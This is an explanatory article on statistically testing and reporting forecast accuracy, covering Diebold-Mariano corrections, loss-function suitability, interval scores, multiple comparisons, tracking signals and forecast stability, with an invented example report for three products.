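The standard error in step 4 assumes that each week's difference is fresh evidence. Forecasts made several weeks ahead break this assumption because they overlap. For a horizon of h periods, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives the usual correction, which replaces the variance of the differences with:

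variance + 2 × (autocovariance at lag 1 + … + autocovariance at lag h − 1)

The autocovariance at lag 1 measures how strongly each difference is related to the one before it. If the forecasts are made four weeks ahead and the differences have correlations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at lags of one, two and three weeks, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 2.8. The statistic for 208 weeks then falls from 2.9 to 1.7.

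A further correction for small samples is to multiply the statistic by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n], where n is the number of forecasts and h is the forecast horizon, and compare the result with Student's t distribution. The factor is 0.98 for 208 four-week-ahead forecasts and 0.93 for 52. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses the correction even with more than 200 observations.

One-step forecasts can need the first correction too. If one method is better for months and then worse for months, the differences are correlated over time at any horizon. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes this as typical of economic data. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) warns that the normal approximation may perform poorly in small samples even after the correction, and uses different critical values.

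### Many products, one shock

Shocks that hit many products at once weaken this test, as they do a coverage check. Suppose the loss differences for 100 products over 52 weeks average 0.4 units, with a standard deviation of 6. A test that treats all 5,200 differences as independent gives a statistic of 4.8. If the differences for products in the same week have a correlation of 0.1, the correct statistic is about 1.5.

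*Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) deals with this by averaging the differences across all products within each week and running the test on the 52 weekly averages. This works however the products are related, as long as distant weeks are only weakly related. In the paper's simulations, many tests that handled the dependence badly found differences that didn't exist, sometimes far too often.

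Qu and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require estimating autocovariances. The analyst divides the test period into a few long blocks, averages the differences in each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the block averages. If four quarters give gains of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and 1.1 units, the mean is 1.2 and the statistic is 3.15, just short of the 3.18 needed for significance with four blocks. Testing each period separately can also reveal differences that are hidden when all periods are averaged. For forecasts of economic growth, Qu and colleagues mostly found no difference between the International Monetary Fund and a survey of private forecasters, except at the peak of the 2008 financial crisis, when the Fund did relatively better.

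### Which metrics suit the test

The loss in the test should match the primary metric. That means squared errors for RMSE and absolute errors for WAPE and MASE on a single series, since both metrics divide every absolute error by the same number, which doesn't change the test statistic.

Diebold and Mariano allowed almost any loss function in their test, but Franses argues that several popular ones don't meet its requirements. The test relies on the central limit theorem, which requires the loss to have a finite mean and variance. Squared, absolute and scaled absolute errors normally have both. Percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors divided by the naive forecast's error may not, because their denominators can be arbitrarily close to zero.

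Franses checked this by simulating 1,000 forecasts from each of two models, repeating this 10,000 times and collecting the test statistics. The statistics followed the normal curve for the three suitable losses but were far from it for the other three. For those three, the distribution also changed with the simulated data, so no single table of critical values would work.

The simulated series vary around zero, where percentage errors are at their worst. For a product that always sells between 900 and 1,100 units, percentage errors are bounded and the test should work reasonably well. The symmetric percentage error can't exceed 200% when all values are positive. Franses's warning therefore applies mainly to products with low sales and, for any product, to ratios of a forecast's error to the naive forecast's error.

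When the actual falls inside both forecasts' intervals, their interval scores differ only by the intervals' widths, which the analyst knows beforehand. Only the misses show whether the narrower interval was justified, so Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, treats the number of misses as the real sample size. A company that compares correct 99% intervals over 52 weeks has a 59% chance of seeing no misses, in which case the narrower intervals automatically score better.

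In Coelho's simulation with 99% intervals and 250 periods, the test declared the narrower intervals significantly better in 12% of samples, compared with at most about 2.5% for a valid test. The usual small-sample corrections didn't fix this, but a version of the test that resamples the data largely did. A report on interval scores should therefore state how many outcomes fell outside the intervals.

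### Whether to test at all

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that choosing a forecast is a decision, not a hypothesis test. Two different methods are almost never exactly equal in accuracy, and a test often leaves them unranked, but the company still has to use one of them. In one of his simulations, a researcher relying on the test could not have chosen between two simple models in about 90% of cases. But each test used only ten forecasts, so much of that indecision comes from the small sample.

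Kunst is right when switching costs nothing, because the company should then take the method with the lower loss. Most companies pay for new software and training and risk errors during the change, so they have a reason to ask for evidence before replacing a method that works. They can use the test to judge how strong the evidence is, but they still have to decide how much the change is worth.

### Trying many methods and reporting the best

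Suppose an analyst tests 20 new methods against the current one and none is really better. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, so if the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The method with the best score will also look more accurate than it is. If the 20 methods are equally accurate but their measured errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2%, the best will look almost 4% better than average.

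The choice of metrics and data has the same effect. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that by picking four datasets, the number most studies report, researchers could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Islam and Mohammed suggest keeping the forecasts fixed, changing one evaluation choice at a time and recording whether the winner changes, which any company can do.

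The best protection against cherry-picking is to write down the primary metric and the decision rule before anyone sees the results. For example, a company could agree to replace the current method if the new one lowers cost at the ordering horizon by at least 3% over 52 weeks, the 95% range for the reduction excludes zero, and no critical product falls below its minimum standard. The rule should also cover unclear results, which will be common. Analysts can still explore other metrics afterwards if they label the findings as ideas for the next test.

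When there are many candidates, the analyst can also demand stronger evidence from each. The simplest way is to divide the 5% by the number of methods. With 20 methods, the statistic must exceed about 3.0, so even the 2.9 from 208 weeks would fall short. This is strict when the methods are similar to one another. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call centers, uses two more refined tools. White's Reality Check tests whether the best candidate beats a chosen benchmark by more than luck would explain, given the number of candidates. The Model Confidence Set needs no benchmark and returns the group of methods that probably contains the best one.

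The Model Confidence Set assumes that the analyst checks the results once, at the end of a period fixed in advance. A manager who checks every Monday and stops when the new method is ahead is more likely to mistake a chance lead for a real one. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) develops a version that allows repeated checks.

### A compact report

A useful report fits on a page. It needs one primary metric tied to the decision, along with the bias, a comparison with a benchmark forecast, and the coverage and interval score of the prediction intervals. Each should be reported by segment and horizon, with the number of forecasts.

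In the example below, Model 1 is the current method and Model 2 is the candidate. The company orders all three products one week ahead, but it is considering a cheaper supplier for product A that needs four weeks' notice. The unit costs are those used to weight the errors, and all the results are invented. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for Model 1.

| Line | A, 1 week ahead | A, 4 weeks ahead | B, 1 week ahead | C, 1 week ahead |
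|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Cost per week, dollars | 85 / 38 | 114 / 109 | 46 / 46 | 281 / 769 |
| Change with Model 2 (95% range) | −47 (−65 to −29) | −5 (−31 to +21) | 0 | +488 (+391 to +586) |
| Cost relative to naive forecast | 0.57 / 0.25 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 1.95 |
| Bias, units per week | +10 / +6 | +12 / +8 | +0.5 / +0.5 | +0.1 / −1.9 |
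| Coverage of 80% intervals | 79% / 81% | 81% / 77% | 83% / 65% | 83% / 50% |
| Interval score | 265 / 120 | 352 / 331 | 68 / 73 | 5.9 / 12.2 |

The report should always include the number of forecasts scored, because a manager can't judge the other lines without it. With a year of weekly results, the margin of error around 80% coverage is about 11 percentage points, so 77% or 83% is no cause for concern. The four-week forecasts overlap, so 52 of them provide less information than 52 independent forecasts would.

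For the one-week orders, Model 2 costs $47 a week less than Model 1 on product A but $488 more on product C. Total cost is $412 a week under Model 1 and $853 under Model 2, so a manager who saw only the total would reject Model 2 and miss the saving on A. A company that doesn't know its costs can use another primary metric that suits the decision, such as squared error for budgets.

**Change and range.** The saving on A is clearly real at one week. At four weeks the range runs from a saving of $31 to a loss of $21, so the case for Model 2 disappears if the company moves to the slower supplier. A report that covers a single method doesn't need this line.

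On product C, Model 2 costs almost twice as much as the naive forecast, which repeats last week's sales. Including the naive forecast also shows whether a good score came from an easy year, which the costs alone can't show. The company can leave it out only if its current method is already the naive forecast.

Model 2's forecast for product C is biased low by 1.9 units a week, which is the product's entire average demand. On product A, a surplus of 6 units on sales of about 1,000 is harmless. Bias matters most when errors accumulate over a lead time or someone adds up the forecasts. The report can omit bias if each period stands alone and the primary metric already accounts for the costs of surpluses and shortages.

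**Coverage.** The two models make identical point forecasts for product B, so the metrics above are the same for both. But Model 2's 80% intervals contain only 65% of actuals, so a planner who uses them to set safety stock will run out of stock too often.

Model 2's interval score on B is only 7% worse, so a manager who looked only at the score might miss the narrow intervals. On A the score falls by more than half while coverage hardly changes, so Model 2's intervals are much narrower and about as reliable. A company that doesn't use intervals can drop both lines. One that orders from a single quantile should replace them with that quantile's pinball loss and the share of actuals above it.

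The sensible choice is Model 2 for product A and Model 1 for products B and C. This saves about $2,400 a year, with a range of roughly $1,500 to $3,400, which the manager has to weigh against the cost of running two models. The decision rule should have allowed a choice by product from the start, because mixing models after seeing the results is another way of selecting whichever happened to score best.

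### Watching the forecast after adoption

The tracking signal, the running sum of errors divided by the MAE, is the usual alarm for bias, with limits of ±4. These fixed limits produce many false alarms because the signal varies more widely as errors accumulate. If a forecast is unbiased and its weekly errors are independent and normal, the signal's standard deviation after n weeks is about 1.25 × √n. The signal then has a 31% chance of being outside the limits in week 10 and a 66% chance in week 52. An analyst who never restarts the sum will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year.

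In 1964, Trigg proposed a widely used alternative that divides a smoothed error by a smoothed absolute error. Each week, the analyst might combine 10% of the new error with 90% of the previous smoothed value. The result stays between −1 and +1, and old errors fade out. If errors are unbiased and independent, the signal would cross limits of about ±0.57 in roughly one week in twenty. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) found that published control limits can produce false alarm rates very different from the stated ones, and that the smoothed signal is substantially better than the plain sum for monitoring exponential smoothing.

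*Using false alarms to improve forecast accuracy* (1991) shows that a false alarm, raised when demand hasn't changed, still correctly indicates that the forecast is biased at that moment. Exponential smoothing moves the forecast in response to a run of chance errors, and the forecast then stays off target for some time.

After an alarm, a planner has to investigate and somebody has to decide what to do next. Katz (2020), in *Monitoring Forecast Models Using Control Charts*, applies rules from factory quality control to decide whether to keep a model, refit it or replace it. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) uses tracking signals to trigger a new choice of model form on 47,982 monthly series, and forces a review after eight periods without an alarm. With 1,000 products and a 5% false alarm rate, planners would face about 50 false alarms a week, so the alarm limits have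 to take into account how many alarms they can investigate.

Coverage also needs monitoring, because intervals can become too narrow while the errors stay centered on zero. Over the latest 26 weeks, actual values should fall outside correct 80% intervals about five times, and ten or more misses would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Kazemzadeh and Naderi suggest setting a policy for when late-arriving sales count as final, so that a delayed invoice doesn't look like a forecast error.

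### Forecasts that keep changing their answer

A January forecast might put June demand at 10,000 units, the February update at 14,000 and the March update at 9,500. By March, the planner may have already ordered for 14,000. This example comes from a 2026 paper by Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, which is unrelated to the inventory study, although both titles begin *Beyond Accuracy*. Accuracy metrics don't capture these swings between updates, just as they don't capture the bullwhip effect.

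*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows what forecast instability can cost. Its simulated seller of perishable goods orders three periods ahead and can revise the order twice, paying more for each late change. Two forecasters had practically the same CRPS at every horizon. One approached the truth from one side, with average revisions of 2 units and then 1, while the other jumped from one side of the truth to the other, with revisions of 6 and 3.

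When the seller ordered the profit-maximizing quantile each time, the stable forecasts led to 0.8% more profit at a high margin and 2.1% more at a low one. Profit was higher with the stable forecasts in about 80% of periods. A seller who ordered only once, at the last moment, gained nothing from stability. The size of the gain depends on the invented costs of revision, but the result shows that equally accurate forecasts can lead to different profits.

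A company can measure stability by averaging the absolute change between successive forecasts for the same period. In the June example, the changes are 4,000 and 4,500 units. The Flip-Flop Index, a meteorological measure, subtracts the range of the forecasts from the total change and averages the result over the sequence. In the example, the total change is 8,500 and the range is 4,500, which leaves 4,000 units of back-and-forth movement. Forecasts that rose steadily from 10,000 to 11,000 to 12,000 would score zero.

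Ma and colleagues instead combine accuracy and stability in one score: the accuracy loss plus a chosen multiple of the distance between successive forecast distributions. They used this score to train seasonal models on 414 hourly series and compared them with conventionally fitted versions. For a typical series, successive forecasts of the same hour varied about 16% less. The mean squared error was 3.9% higher one hour ahead but up to 6% lower 9 to 12 hours ahead.

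The score also penalizes justified revisions. If a cold spell raises demand for winter coats, the forecast should rise, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats this like any other change. A forecast that never changes would get a perfect stability score but may be useless. Stability is therefore best used to choose between methods of similar accuracy, and only where the company commits to plans early and changing them costs money.

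### Questions that expose a weak evaluation

- Did the software drop the periods with zero sales?
- What is the denominator of each percentage or scaled error, and which period does it come from?
- Is the total an average of averages? If one region has an MAE of 5 units over 900 forecasts and another has 25 over 100, the average of the two is 15, but the average over all forecasts is 7.
- Which products, weeks or failed forecasts are missing? Kazemzadeh and Naderi require any total to disclose incomplete coverage.
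- How many methods, metrics and test periods did the analyst try, and who chose the one in the report?
- Did both methods forecast the same items from the same origins, at the horizon where the company commits its money?
- How many independent weeks does the result rest on?
- How many misses lie behind the coverage figure and the interval score?
- What result would have persuaded the company to keep its current method? If nobody can answer, there was no decision rule.
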